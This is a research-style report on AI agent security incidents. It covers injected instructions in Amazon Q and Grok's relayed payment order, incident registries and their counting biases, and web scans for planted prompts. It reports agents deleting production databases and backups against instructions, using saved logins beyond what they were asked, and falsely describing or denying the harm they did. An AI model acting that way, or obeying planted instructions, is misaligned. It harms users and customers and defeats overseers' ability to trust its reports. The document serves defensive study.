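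404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reported that the hacker wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater" and claimed to have got in simply by submitting a pull request. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the extension's build system held a GitHub token with more access than it needed, and the hacker used it to add code that went into the next release automatically. In a related bulletin, AWS (2025) described a weakness in its build service that could let someone extract such a token through a pull request. If the hacker used that weakness, the two accounts are consistent.

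No one is known to have lost files. AWS said that a syntax error stopped the malicious code from working, so it made no changes to any customer's environment. The vulnerability entry, *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), adds that the code did run whenever a user launched the extension, but its call to the agent failed. AWS reached its conclusion by inspecting the code rather than customers' machines, which seems sufficient because code that cannot make the call will fail on every machine. The hacker's mistake (or restraint) protected the users who received the code, and no safeguard that AWS has described would have stopped a version without the error.

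The immediate cause was a malicious component: the instruction was part of the Q extension itself, which would presumably have passed it to the agent as an ordinary request. The agent in Cline's project, by contrast, came across its instruction in something it was reading for a user. A defence based on distrusting retrieved content would therefore not have helped with Q. Tighter limits on the build token would have prevented the change, and a review of each release could have caught it.

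AWS withdrew version 1.84.0 and released a clean one on 24 July. McLaughlin, a reporter for The Information, wrote that the hacker had wanted to see whether Amazon would admit the problem, and that Amazon had not done so.

### The payment that Grok passed on

A third case involved a transfer of money. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people publicly on X. Bankr lets X users trade cryptocurrency by posting messages to its bot. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* explains that Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every account that interacts with it, and that whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Grok's account had interacted with Bankr, so it had a wallet, which Bankr's founder said nobody at xAI administered.

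An X user first sent this wallet a digital membership token, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*. CryptoSlate found that the token widened what the wallet was allowed to transfer. The user then asked Grok to translate a Morse code message and relay it to Bankr's bot. The translation was a payment order, and the bot carried it out, sending 3 billion units of a minor cryptocurrency called DRB to the address in the order.

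The injected text was the immediate cause, but it relied on Bankr's rule that a post from Grok's account could authorize spending Grok's money. That rule is reasonable for a person, who normally means what they post, but Grok will post a translation of whatever a stranger gives it. Hardy's compiler had the same problem when it wrote to the billing file because a user told it to. In this case, though, Grok and the wallet belonged to two different companies, and perhaps neither had considered how the two systems would interact. Grok would only have needed to translate the text, not decide to pay anyone, and translation is harmless for a chatbot if no other program treats its output as commands.

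Sources disagree about the loss. The AI Incident Database values the transfer at about $200,000, while BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* gives the lower figure in its title. The recipient quickly sold the tokens. Bankr says about 80% of the funds were returned and the remaining 20% is in dispute, which would be about $30,000 on BeInCrypto's valuation. A news item on the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC's site says all of the money was returned. The transfer is not in doubt, but the claim of a lasting loss depends on Bankr's statement, and it isn't clear who would bear that loss.

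These three cases exclude attackers who run their own agents. The AI Incident Database's page on *AI agent systems* includes one such campaign, which Anthropic reported in November 2025. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state jailbroke Claude Code and used it to automate most of the work of breaking into roughly 30 targets. The campaign had real victims, but the agent was doing what its operator wanted, so the incident provides little evidence about whether a stranger's text can make someone's agent act against them.

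### Replit and other deletions without an attacker

Agents also do damage when nobody is attacking them, and this appears to be more common in the public record. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collects 72 incidents with real-world harm, 62 of which had no attacker.

The best-known incident happened in July 2025, when SaaStr, which runs a community for software founders, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, an online programming service. The user had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission, but the agent ran commands that deleted the production database, which held the live data. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. The agent also gave a false account of what it had done, so its explanation could not serve as evidence.

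The model disobeyed an instruction to change nothing, but that instruction existed only as text in the conversation. The agent held credentials for the production database, and according to Kumar and colleagues it issued several consequential commands without anyone approving each one. According to the incident report that Wang and colleagues followed, the cause was that the agent's development work shared a database with the live site. In their reconstruction, current models wiped the live data in about half of the runs with a shared database and in none of the 15 runs with a temporary one. This supports the report's explanation, though a reconstruction cannot show what happened in the original session.

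The immediate cause was the agent's own decision, and the permission that made the damage possible was write access to live data during work that did not need it. A separate development database would have made the same commands harmless, whether the model had ignored the freeze, forgotten it or misunderstood what its commands would do. Nobody outside Replit can tell which of those happened.

DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data, lost its whole production system, including its database, when Claude Code ran a command that removed it. The command was part of Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure from a written description. Terraform worked as designed once the agent chose to run the command. The deletion was possible only because the agent had access to a cloud account with permission to delete everything in it. Wang and colleagues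 use this case to argue that such a deletion could come from a careless model, too much authority or a misunderstood task, and that each of these would need a different fix.

Backups protect against accidental deletion by an agent only if the agent can't delete them too. In April 2026 an agent in Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses, along with all its backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes this to the agent misinterpreting a routine task. The platform was down for 30 hours, and its customers lost reservations and customer records. The OECD's monitor generates these summaries with AI, so the finer details may be unreliable. If the outline is right, the decisive permission was access to both the data and its backups, and the immediate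 cause was again the agent's decision.

Those harmed in the PocketOS incident included rental firms that had not chosen to use an agent. They were customers of PocketOS, a software supplier, whose developer tool deleted their bookings. An approval prompt would have asked someone at PocketOS, not the rental firms, to allow the deletion.

### Agents that reached real systems uninvited

According to Wang and colleagues, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to health portals run by the Australian government, including one for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and the government began to investigate in September 2026. They reconstructed the incident using a browser with a user's login saved, and in 14 of 15 runs the models used that login to enter the restricted part of the portal. If their reconstruction is faithful, the saved login gave the agent access, and the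 immediate cause was its decision to use it. A person would probably understand that being logged in to a site is different from having been asked to go there, but for an agent with a browser, the login is just part of the environment and lets it open the page.

It is less clear whether this unauthorised access counts as harm. It had a consequence, since a government had to investigate, but an agent that opens pages it should not have may leave nobody measurably worse off. Accurate incident records can cover events as different as unauthorised access and the deletion of a database.

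Testing can also cause incidents. The AI Incident Database lists, under the date 30 July 2026, an evaluation of hacking ability in which Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly compromised a real company's production infrastructure. Such evaluations ask a model to attack something, so the harm it can do depends largely on which systems it can reach. In this case, the test had a network route to an outside company's systems. Without that route, the model could not have reached them, even if it had chosen the wrong target or mistaken a real system for part of the exercise. Going by the database's description, the immediate cause was the model's own action, not a prompt injection.

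### Missing logs, disputed causes and silent victims

Unlike demonstrations, case reports can establish that a chain of events ran to completion outside a laboratory and how it harmed someone. Cline's account is unusually good on both points. It identifies the agent's tools, the cache, the mistake with the credential and the exact change to the package. The company also compared every release from the period with its source code to check that only one was bad. Amazon's bulletins are shorter, but they identify the token and explain why the code failed.

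Most reports give much less detail. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, collected cases for *Documented AI Agent Incidents* and found that public accounts often contained so little information that they were hard to grade and interpret. The most useful record would be a log of what the agent read, which tools it called and what they returned, but companies seldom publish one. Information about permissions is especially scarce. Kumar and colleagues wanted to record each agent's access to tools, but had to enter "unknown" in all 487 of their records. One can often infer some of an agent's access from what it did, since an agent that deleted a database must have been able to delete it. But this establishes only the minimum access the agent had, not how much more it had or who granted it.

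Reports can also be wrong. When Wang and colleagues checked 253 incident records against the most detailed source available, they corrected 76, usually changing a number, a date or the name of a model. Some errors concern the cause. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. Companies also have reasons to prefer one explanation over another. A customer may blame the model, while the model's developer may blame the permissions the customer set. Both can be right, since removing either cause might have prevented the harm. When this section calls one of them the "nearest" cause, it identifies where in the sequence things went wrong without judging who should have prevented the harm.

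Victims have mostly not spoken publicly. The AI Incident Database holds five reports on the Cline release, one from Khan, two from security firms and two from Cline itself. None is from a person who found OpenClaw on their computer, and some of those people may never have noticed it. Businesses that did notice a loss may prefer not to disclose that they gave an agent access to their production systems. METR's collection is also skewed towards companies that publish their failures. Of its 24 incidents from public sources, 21 came from documents that Anthropic publishes about its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Such companies will look more accident-prone than those that don't publish, and a small firm whose agent leaked a customer list may not appear in any record.

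## What incident registries count

Case reports can explain how a particular harm came about, but a handful of them can't show which kinds of harm are common. Two catalogues of agent incidents published in autumn 2026 are large enough for useful counts. Kumar and colleagues released the Agent Incident Registry, with 487 records, in September, and Wang and colleagues released ROGUE-AI, with 199 incidents, in November. In ROGUE-AI, injection accounts for 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped products, but only 2 of the 72 incidents that caused harm outside tests and demonstrations. Part of that gap probably reflects what happens to agents in practice, and part comes from how events get into a catalogue.

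### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, vulnerability advisories, researchers' disclosures, press reports and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. Each record needs a retrievable source and a quoted sentence from it that establishes the event. They set aside another 52 leads that failed this test. A quotation shows only that a source made a claim, and Kumar and colleagues did not reproduce the events. One curator assigned or settled the labels, and a second person reviewed every record with those labels visible. This kind of review catches slips but can't show whether two people working separately would have agreed.

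The most important label separates realised harm from demonstrated capability. For example, the registry lists EchoLeak as demonstrated, although the title of the academic case study of the attack includes "real-world" and "exploit". Another label gives how the event became public, such as through responsible disclosure, in which someone reports a weakness to the vendor so that the vendor can fix it. The table shows how many records involved realised harm, first for the whole registry and then for the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. The narrower group excludes cases such as a person acting on a model's bad advice.

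| How the event became public | Realised harm, all records | Realised harm, generative agent acted |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 92 of 110 | 44 of 56 |
| Failure without an adversary | 87 of 92 | 34 of 38 |
| Responsible disclosure | 2 of 199 | 2 of 164 |
| Research demonstration | 3 of 86 | 1 of 78 |
| Total | 184 of 487 (38%) | 81 of 336 (24%) |

The harm is concentrated in the first two rows, as expected. Attacks and accidents often come to light because they hurt someone, whereas a researcher who reports a flaw normally takes care to hurt nobody. Only five of the 285 disclosures and demonstrations involved harm. One is probably the Cline release. In another, Copilot returned the contents of private code repositories, including working credentials, from a cache. In a third, a demonstration ran code on the machines of 16 people who had not consented.

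Kumar and colleagues work for Anaconda, a software company that sells agent-security products, and they declare this as a conflict of interest. Anaconda announced that it was buying Enkrypt AI, the security firm whose website hosts the registry, and now sells Enkrypt AI by Anaconda as protection against prompt injection and data leaks. A company in that business benefits from a long list of incidents. Kumar and colleagues do argue against the most alarming readings of their numbers, and anyone can follow a record to its source. It is harder for an outsider to check which events the team looked for and how it settled borderline cases. The team planned a correction process independent of Anaconda, but it was not running when they closed the dataset.

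### Why 24% is not a deployment risk

The 24% is a share of published records, not of agents or tasks, so it doesn't mean that an agent has a roughly one-in-four chance of causing harm. Of the 255 records without realised harm, 239 are disclosures and demonstrations. If researchers published twice as many of these next year, the share would fall even if agents harmed as many people as before.

A single prolific publisher can lower the share of records with realised harm. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realised harm. Excluding that site raises the share from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. Neither figure is a better estimate of risk than 24%, because the number of agents that ran without incident is still unknown.

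The number of harms in a registry depends on three quantities:

$$R = E \cdot p \cdot q$$

Here $E$ is exposure, the number of times that agents in use encounter hostile content. For accidents, $E$ instead counts the ordinary hazards that agents encounter, such as a test that runs on live data. The chance that an encounter ends in harm is $p$, and $q$ is the share of harms that are noticed, published and found by a curator. A deployment risk is $p$, or $E \cdot p$ for a given period and number of agents. Kumar and colleagues have only $R$, so the 81 harms could have come from an enormous number of mostly safe encounters or from a small number of very dangerous ones. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the public guide to the records, warns that "Counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked."

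The problem also affects a comparison that seems useful for deciding whether to keep approval prompts. Among the 336 records, 8% of those where a person had to approve consequential actions involved realised harm, compared with 54% of those where the agent was fully autonomous. But 23 of the 25 records with approval are disclosures or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 with full autonomy. Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the whole registry as if every group had the same mix of disclosure routes, and got 41% with approval and 45% with full autonomy. That calculation relies on very few harmful incidents with approval, so it doesn't show that approval is useless.

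### The ROGUE-AI catalogue

Wang and colleagues used AI agents to search the web for incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. They found 253, verified 244 and kept 199 of those. They kept only incidents in which the agent chose the action that caused the harm or achieved the attacker's goal. This excluded failures of a vendor's own infrastructure and cases where an agent did what its malicious owner wanted. They also excluded incidents that they could reproduce only by training a model, because they built the catalogue partly to supply cases for controlled reruns.

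Of these, 72 caused harm in the wild, 89 were attacks demonstrated on shipped products, 28 came from vendors' evaluations of their models, and 10 were attack campaigns described in threat reports.

No attacker was involved in 62 of the 72 incidents with harm in the wild. The most common cause was a wrong target (23 incidents), as when an agent deletes the live database instead of a test copy. Unchecked authority was second (21 incidents), where the agent did roughly what its user asked but took a drastic step that a human process would have required someone to confirm. Attackers were involved in the other ten incidents, two of which were injections. The Cline release and the payment that Grok passed on would both fit in this last group as injections.

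Language models also assigned the labels. Two models from different vendors labelled each incident, and a third settled disagreements on 134 of them. One of the researchers read a random sample of 30 incidents and agreed with the final labels for attacker and root cause every time. The third model then relabelled the 72 incidents in the wild without seeing the earlier answers. Its new labels matched the earlier ones on whether there was an attacker for 66 incidents, and on the root cause for 55. A few incidents could therefore belong in another category, but even if all six incidents with disputed attacker labels did involve an attacker, at least 56 of the 72 would not.

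The catalogue grew quickly in 2026, mostly because of accidents and other failures without an attacker. Incidents with an attacker rose from 50 in 2025 to 59 in the first ten months of 2026, while those without one rose from 13 to 77. At the same pace, the full year would have about 71 incidents with an attacker, roughly 40% more than in 2025, and about 92 without one, roughly seven times as many.

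Some of that sevenfold growth may come from publishing habits. By subtraction, 27 of the 90 incidents without an attacker came from vendors' evaluations, which usually become public only if the vendor publishes them. Anthropic's products appear in 53 of the 199 incidents and OpenAI's in 50. Wang and colleagues attribute such totals to the size and openness of each company's user base and to the evaluations the two companies publish. People also used agents more in 2026. If use grew by more than 40%, the number of recorded attacks per agent in use fell, but the catalogue contains no usage figures to check this against.

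### How definitions move the totals

The figure of two injections depends partly on how Wang and colleagues classify malicious components. They label an incident "untrusted instruction", their term for the cause behind injection, if the agent followed text from a channel such as a web page or an email. They label it "untrusted component" if a tool, package or skill was itself malicious, or changed after someone approved it. Invariant Labs' hostile tool description could reasonably go under either heading, since the agent read and followed instructions that a third party had written. The catalogue has 82 incidents in the injection category and 21 in the component category. Combining them would raise injection's share of the catalogue from 41% to 52%.

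It would make less difference to harm in the wild. Apart from the two injections, only eight of the 72 incidents in that group had an attacker, so including malicious components would bring the total to ten at most.

The ten attack campaigns from threat reports are another borderline group, which Wang and colleagues list separately from the 72 incidents with harm in the wild. If all ten campaigns harmed someone and were counted with the 72, the share of incidents without an attacker would fall from 86% to 76%. The number of injections in that group would rise by at most four, because only four of the 82 injections are listed as neither demonstrated attacks nor harm in the wild.

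The balance is very different in Kumar and colleagues' registry, where 44 of the 81 realised harms by generative agents came from attacks in the wild and 34 (42%) from failures without an adversary. Part of the difference must come from scope. The registry's in-the-wild category includes misuse and campaigns, and its scheme allows for attackers who operate their own agents, whom Wang and colleagues exclude. It also starts in 2022, whereas theirs starts in 2025. Whether accidents or attacks are more common therefore depends partly on whether a criminal's use of a coding agent counts as an agent incident.

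The whole registry also contains 44 records about physical systems, such as self-driving vehicles, that don't use generative AI. All but one involved realised harm, and they account for 43 of the 87 harms without an adversary in the left-hand column of the table. The right-hand column is therefore more relevant to agents that read email or run commands.

METR's collection has 44 incidents in which an agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intention, so deleting the wrong folder by mistake would not qualify. METR chose 18 of them from a larger number in its own evaluations because they seemed the most interesting. The OECD's monitor also counts hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. One entry, *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps as Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Outpaces* (2026), reports a security vendor's warning about possible future breaches. A total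 that includes such entries can rise even if no one has been harmed.

Even with an agreed definition, a record is a poor guide to an incident's scale. Kumar and colleagues give one record to a campaign or a coordinated advisory regardless of how many people it affected, so a release that thousands of people download counts the same as an accident in which one user loses some files.

### Harms and successes that leave no record

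Catalogues can include only what someone noticed, and deleted data is much easier to notice than leaked data. If an agent deletes a production database, the application stops working and people look for the cause, but if it sends a stranger a copy of a document, the original is still there. Loss of data was the most common harm in ROGUE-AI's 72 incidents in the wild, with 32 cases, while data leaked in ten. Disclosure of data, which victims can easily miss, was the most common harm in the 76 injections that researchers demonstrated, with 44 cases.

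The agent may not tell its owner about the harm either. In Wang and colleagues' reruns, one model's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. An owner who notices something wrong may be unable to trace it to planted text, because applications often log too little about the function calls through which such text enters (Cai, Kim and Liu, *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, 2026).

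These gaps make the comparison between accidents and injection less certain, but only very large gaps would reverse it. For injection to have caused as many harms as the 62 incidents without an attacker, a harm from injection would need to be about 31 times less likely than an accident to enter the catalogue. This is conceivable for quiet data leaks, but harder to believe for stolen money or a tampered software release, which somebody usually notices. Accidents probably caused more harm than injection over this period, but 62 to 2 is a poor estimate of how much more. The ratio also does not show that an agent handles a hostile email better than an ordinary hazard, because agents may meet ordinary hazards far more often.

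Accidents go unrecorded too. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which Hasan and Biswas searched 16,586 GitHub issues about coding tools and identified 547 operational safety failures. That is more than either catalogue contains, even though the study covered only one kind of agent and one kind of source. Language probably affects the counts as well, since Kumar and colleagues searched in English and relied on English summaries for some events outside the English-speaking world.

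Registries are even less likely to record successful defences. A company has little reason to announce that its sandbox blocked a tool call, and it may not know that the call came from an attack. A sandbox that stopped 99 attacks and let one through could appear in a registry once, as a failure. Kumar and colleagues left control outcomes out of their analysis because the sources for 390 of their 487 records had no information on how any control had performed.

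### The comparison with aviation

Kumar and colleagues compare their registry with the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976. American pilots, air traffic controllers and others report incidents to it voluntarily. Like the registry, ASRS merges reports of the same event. In 1994 it received 32,272 reports describing 26,413 incidents. Its biases are well understood. According to ASRS, about 96% of reports came from pilots and roughly 3% from controllers, so the database contained many more pilot errors than controller errors. Software at control centres was good at detecting when aircraft strayed from their altitude or course, so a disproportionate number of reports were about those deviations.

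Such a database can still establish a minimum number of incidents and help people find hazards. Pilots and others reported 34,404 altitude overshoots from 1988 to 1994, so at least that many happened. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, advises against using the reports to determine distributions or trends but considers them potentially very effective for identifying safety problems to investigate.

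If its labels are right, the ROGUE-AI registry shows that at least two injections caused harm in the wild, but not that only two did. Kumar and colleagues looked for hazards that tests miss by comparing their registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which an attacker plants instructions in a tool's output. None of those cases covers an agent that does damage unprompted, but the registry has 92 failures without an adversary. This comparison requires evidence that such failures happen, but not an incident rate.

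Aviation has some advantages that agent registries lack. The FAA offers people limited immunity from enforcement if they report within ten days, and the reporting system protects their identity. Regulators and airlines also count flights, so they can calculate accident rates. By contrast, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) finds that no standard exists for reporting security incidents involving agents. Such a standard could cover the user's prompts and other details that would help explain an incident, as Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan suggest in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025).

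Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, is drafting a framework called the Shared AI Findings Exchange. Participating companies would have to disclose certain agent incidents and preserve detailed records of them. If the scheme works, it will raise $q$, the share of harms that become public, and recorded incidents will increase even if agents are no more dangerous than before. To turn those counts into rates, the companies would also have to disclose how much they use agents and how often those agents encounter hostile content.

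## Searches for injected instructions on the open web

Outsiders can't see how often agents encounter hostile content, but they can download a large part of the public web and search it for text addressed to AI systems. Google and a team of independent and university researchers have each done this. Both found that website owners plant instructions for AI systems, mostly as jokes, to deter automated copying, or to promote something. Attempts at theft were rare. Saved copies of web pages can't show whether an agent ever read or obeyed the instructions.

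### Two scans of the same archive

Both teams used Common Crawl, a free archive that publishes regular snapshots of billions of web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), about half of the October 2025 snapshot. Running a detection model on every page would have cost too much, so they searched for phrases typical of planted instructions. They took these phrases from earlier research and swapped in synonyms, which produced a list of 3,963.

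The phrases matched 27,860 times, and two reviewers divided the matches between them. They accepted every match in an HTTP header, the technical information a server sends ahead of a page, because there is no ordinary reason for such phrases to appear there. For the rest, they judged whether the text instructed a machine or only discussed such instructions, often labelling groups of similar matches together. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000.

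Khodayari and colleagues also give a larger total of 15,387 instructions, which is useful for describing the content of planted instructions but not for estimating how common they are. It includes 3,312 instructions from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. The researchers queried these directly for the phrases, so the results don't show how many servers lack them. Dividing the larger total by 1.2 billion therefore gives a misleading rate of one in 78,000.

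In April 2026, Google published its scan of several Common Crawl snapshots, each containing 2 to 3 billion pages. Google searched for well-known phrases to find candidate pages, used its Gemini model to assess the intent of the suspicious text and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and had people review what remained. Google described the kinds of instruction it found and gave examples, but no page counts.

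Google gives only one figure, a 32% relative rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. It doesn't give a starting number, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. Some of the rise could also be due to the snapshots covering different sites. Google takes it as a sign of growing interest among attackers and expects more and better attempts.

### Why most matches are false alarms

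When Google searched for the phrases alone, most results were harmless research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. A page that quotes a planted instruction as an example contains the same words as a page that uses it. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a report for the security company Forcepoint, Sewani explains that a detector therefore has to consider context, such as whether the page hides the text and whether the text gives an instruction or quotes one.

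Khodayari and colleagues' search phrases matched text on 999 hosts in Common Crawl, but only 285 of those hosts had a real planted instruction, so 71% were false alarms.

Rarity makes it worse. Suppose a detector caught every planted instruction and wrongly flagged only one ordinary page in 10,000. Across 1.2 billion pages, it would flag about 120,000 ordinary pages along with the 9,676 real ones:

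$$\frac{9{,}676}{9{,}676 + 120{,}000} \approx 7\%$$

Only 7% of its alarms would be correct, even though most people would call such a detector excellent.

Some pages are hard to classify even for a person. A report on planted instructions from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens with a notice telling AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to obey the commands it quotes. Khodayari and colleagues counted any text that functions as an instruction to an automated system, so this notice might well qualify, although its purpose is to protect the agent. Google has a separate category for helpful guidance of this sort, such as a site owner's request that AI summaries include relevant context.

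Simple phrase counts are weak evidence of a trend in injected instructions, because they also rise when more people write about prompt injection. *Hidden prompts in HTML*, an article by the web-data company Dataprovider, reports that the number of sites containing one well-known phrase jumped in July 2024 and kept growing through 2025, but people were also writing much more about prompt injection in those years.

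### What the instructions ask for

Khodayari and colleagues grouped their 15,387 instructions by meaning and labelled each group by hand. An instruction can have more than one purpose, so the rows in the table overlap. The last column counts instructions with jailbreak-style wording.

| Purpose | Instructions | Hosts | With jailbreak-style wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it output nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 | 4,080 |
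| Stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 | 2,499 |
| Make AI visitors reveal themselves | 3,096 | 245 | 1,139 |
| Replace the AI system's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 | 1,609 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 | 315 |
| Obtain secrets or the developer's instructions | 13 | 10 | 4 |

The most common targets were programs that collect web text in bulk. The most frequent instruction, a request for random numbers, was found on 373 hosts. It would spoil the collected data but would not harm people using agents for tasks such as booking a flight. The disruption row also includes 157 instructions to run a damaging command, such as deleting files or a database. Together with the 13 attempts to obtain secrets, these make up about 1% of the total.

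Google found much the same mixture of pranks, search promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away, including one page that lures them to another page that never finishes loading. It found few attempts at data theft, and the example it shows was a website author's experiment. Google did not see significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

About 99% of the instructions tell the model to drop its current task and do something else. The figure is this high partly because many of the search phrases express that command. The search would probably have missed a page that persuaded an agent with a false but plausible claim, without telling it to disregard anything.

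In the Common Crawl data, site operators wrote 81% of the instructions, and 18% were in material that platforms host for others, such as job advertisements. Another 220, or 1.8%, were in comments and other contributions from users. Comments planted on someone else's site are the closest web equivalent of the GitHub attacks, in which a stranger used a project's own pages to reach its agent. They seem to be unusual on the open web, at least in wording that the search phrases would match.

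Many of the instructions are also old. Khodayari and colleagues checked the Internet Archive for earlier copies of the pages. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained a planted instruction, so those instructions date from 2024 or earlier. Website owners who added a line against scrapers in 2024 probably didn't have agents that could spend money in mind.

### Whether models obeyed

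Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions work. They sampled 100 different instructions and asked 13 models to summarise the page that contained each one. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs, and the researchers read every answer. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs (1.6%). The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for commercial models with unpublished designs.

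Models followed the planted instructions 3.9% of the time when the researchers stripped a page down to plain text, compared with 1.1% when the models received the page's HTML. HTML can reveal that a passage is invisible to human visitors, whereas in plain text it looks like any other paragraph. The rate was lowest, at 0.2%, when models received the server's complete raw response, but about a quarter of those runs ended in an error, mostly because the input was too long for the model. In six runs, a model pointed out the planted instruction and followed it anyway.

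These models had no tools, so the worst they could do was write a bad summary. The test also used instructions that people had already put on their websites, many of them crude. It does not show how well a careful attacker would do against an agent with access to email.

### Reports from companies that sell defences

Security companies have also published injected instructions they found, and some of these look much more like crime. All the companies below sell protection against such attacks, so they have an interest in making the attacks sound serious. They also see sites and traffic that Common Crawl misses.

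Unit 42 described 13 cases in March 2026. In the most elaborate, a scam page advertising military glasses contained 24 planted instructions, apparently to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this working against a deployed ad checker. It also reported that 14.2% of the attempts it detected aimed to destroy data, but did not give the total number of attempts. It rates severity by what an instruction is meant to do, regardless of how likely it is to succeed. A hidden comment telling any agent that reads it to delete its database is therefore rated "critical", even if no agent with a database ever visits the site.

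Sewani's ten examples, published in April, include a request for a $5,000 payment and an attempt to obtain a secret key. Others are harder to take seriously. One is an instruction to write a poem about corn, and another is an instruction to credit the site's author and keep mentioning cows. A third is labelled "AI funnies", which Sewani interprets as cover in case somebody inspects the code, though it seems more likely that it was a joke.

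Sewani also argues that similar wording on several sites suggests organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found far more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the instructions they found, but said their data did not show coordination. People who copy a joke from each other would produce the same pattern. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

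The strongest evidence of an attempt to make money from agents comes from Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026. One site posed as documentation for programming software and used search-engine tricks to attract visitors. The site used text hidden from human visitors to instruct agents to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. It also accepted a small cryptocurrency payment and then displayed a fake key. Zscaler traced ten similar sites to one GitHub account. This looks like a planned operation, and a $3 charge might well pass as a routine development expense.

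Zscaler did not identify an agent that had paid. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site asked for, and the site was also trying to trick human developers. Zscaler built its own agent, with a payment tool and no spending limit, and tested it in a sandbox using 26 models, four of which paid. A second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and tried to make AI systems recommend it as the real one. Two of the 26 models accepted it as genuine in at least one version of the test, but none did when they also had the official site for comparison.

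The companies' lists overlap. Unit 42 and Sewani both include the $5,000 page, and Unit 42 and Zscaler both include a page that pushes agents to buy running shoes. Adding the lists together would count some sites twice. The overlap also suggests that there were still few enough openly criminal pages for different companies to keep finding the same ones.

Check Point, another security company, examined inputs to AI systems it monitors, which are closer to actual use than a crawl of web pages. According to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), detections of long malicious prompts rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of observed prompts in May. However, Check Point inferred the link to indirect injection from the prompts' length, because text planted in documents and web pages tends to be longer than what an attacker types into a chat. New customers,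 a better detector or companies testing their own systems could also have raised the number, and three months is a short period.

Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools for attacking agents this way, which is further evidence of intent.

### Attempts reported as successes

Some accounts of this research describe attempted attacks as successful. AI News (2026) wrote that web pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents" and attributed the warning to Google's researchers. Google had reported what the pages contained and had not observed any agent following the instructions in them.

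Zscaler's findings were also misreported, in an incident database. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) says that the two campaigns caused financial losses and classifies the harm as realised. But Zscaler showed only its own agents making payments, in a sandbox with no real money. Zscaler may have contributed to the mistake by describing its sandbox results as "measurable real-world impact". Counting this entry as an injection with a victim would raise the total from the two in the ROGUE-AI catalogue to three.

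### From pages to exposure

In Khodayari and colleagues' sample, about one page in 124,000 contained a planted instruction. One user's agent would rarely open such a page, but if a company's agents opened 10 million similar pages a day, they would encounter about 80 with planted instructions, mostly instructions to do something nonsensical.

Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of planted instructions among the 10,000 most popular sites and the highest concentration among sites ranked between 100,000 and one million. An agent that mostly visits well-known sites should therefore meet fewer planted instructions than one that opens pages at random. However, the scammers in Zscaler's report were pushing their pages up the search results, where an agent looking for a software package might choose them.

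The agent also has to receive the text. Just over half of the 15,387 instructions were in HTTP headers, which a browsing tool would leave out if it passed only the words on a page to the model. Exposure depends on which pages agents open and what their tools extract, so the best evidence of it would be in the records of the companies that run agents.

### Channels that the scans do not cover

Common Crawl skips pages that require a login and sites that refuse crawlers, so it lacks most social media. It also has no access to email, calendars or private documents, where EchoLeak and the attacks on Gemini began. Check Point Research noted phishing campaigns in which attackers use invisible text to try to get emails past AI-powered spam filters. The attackers are targeting the filter, but the same emails would also reach an assistant that reads the mailbox.

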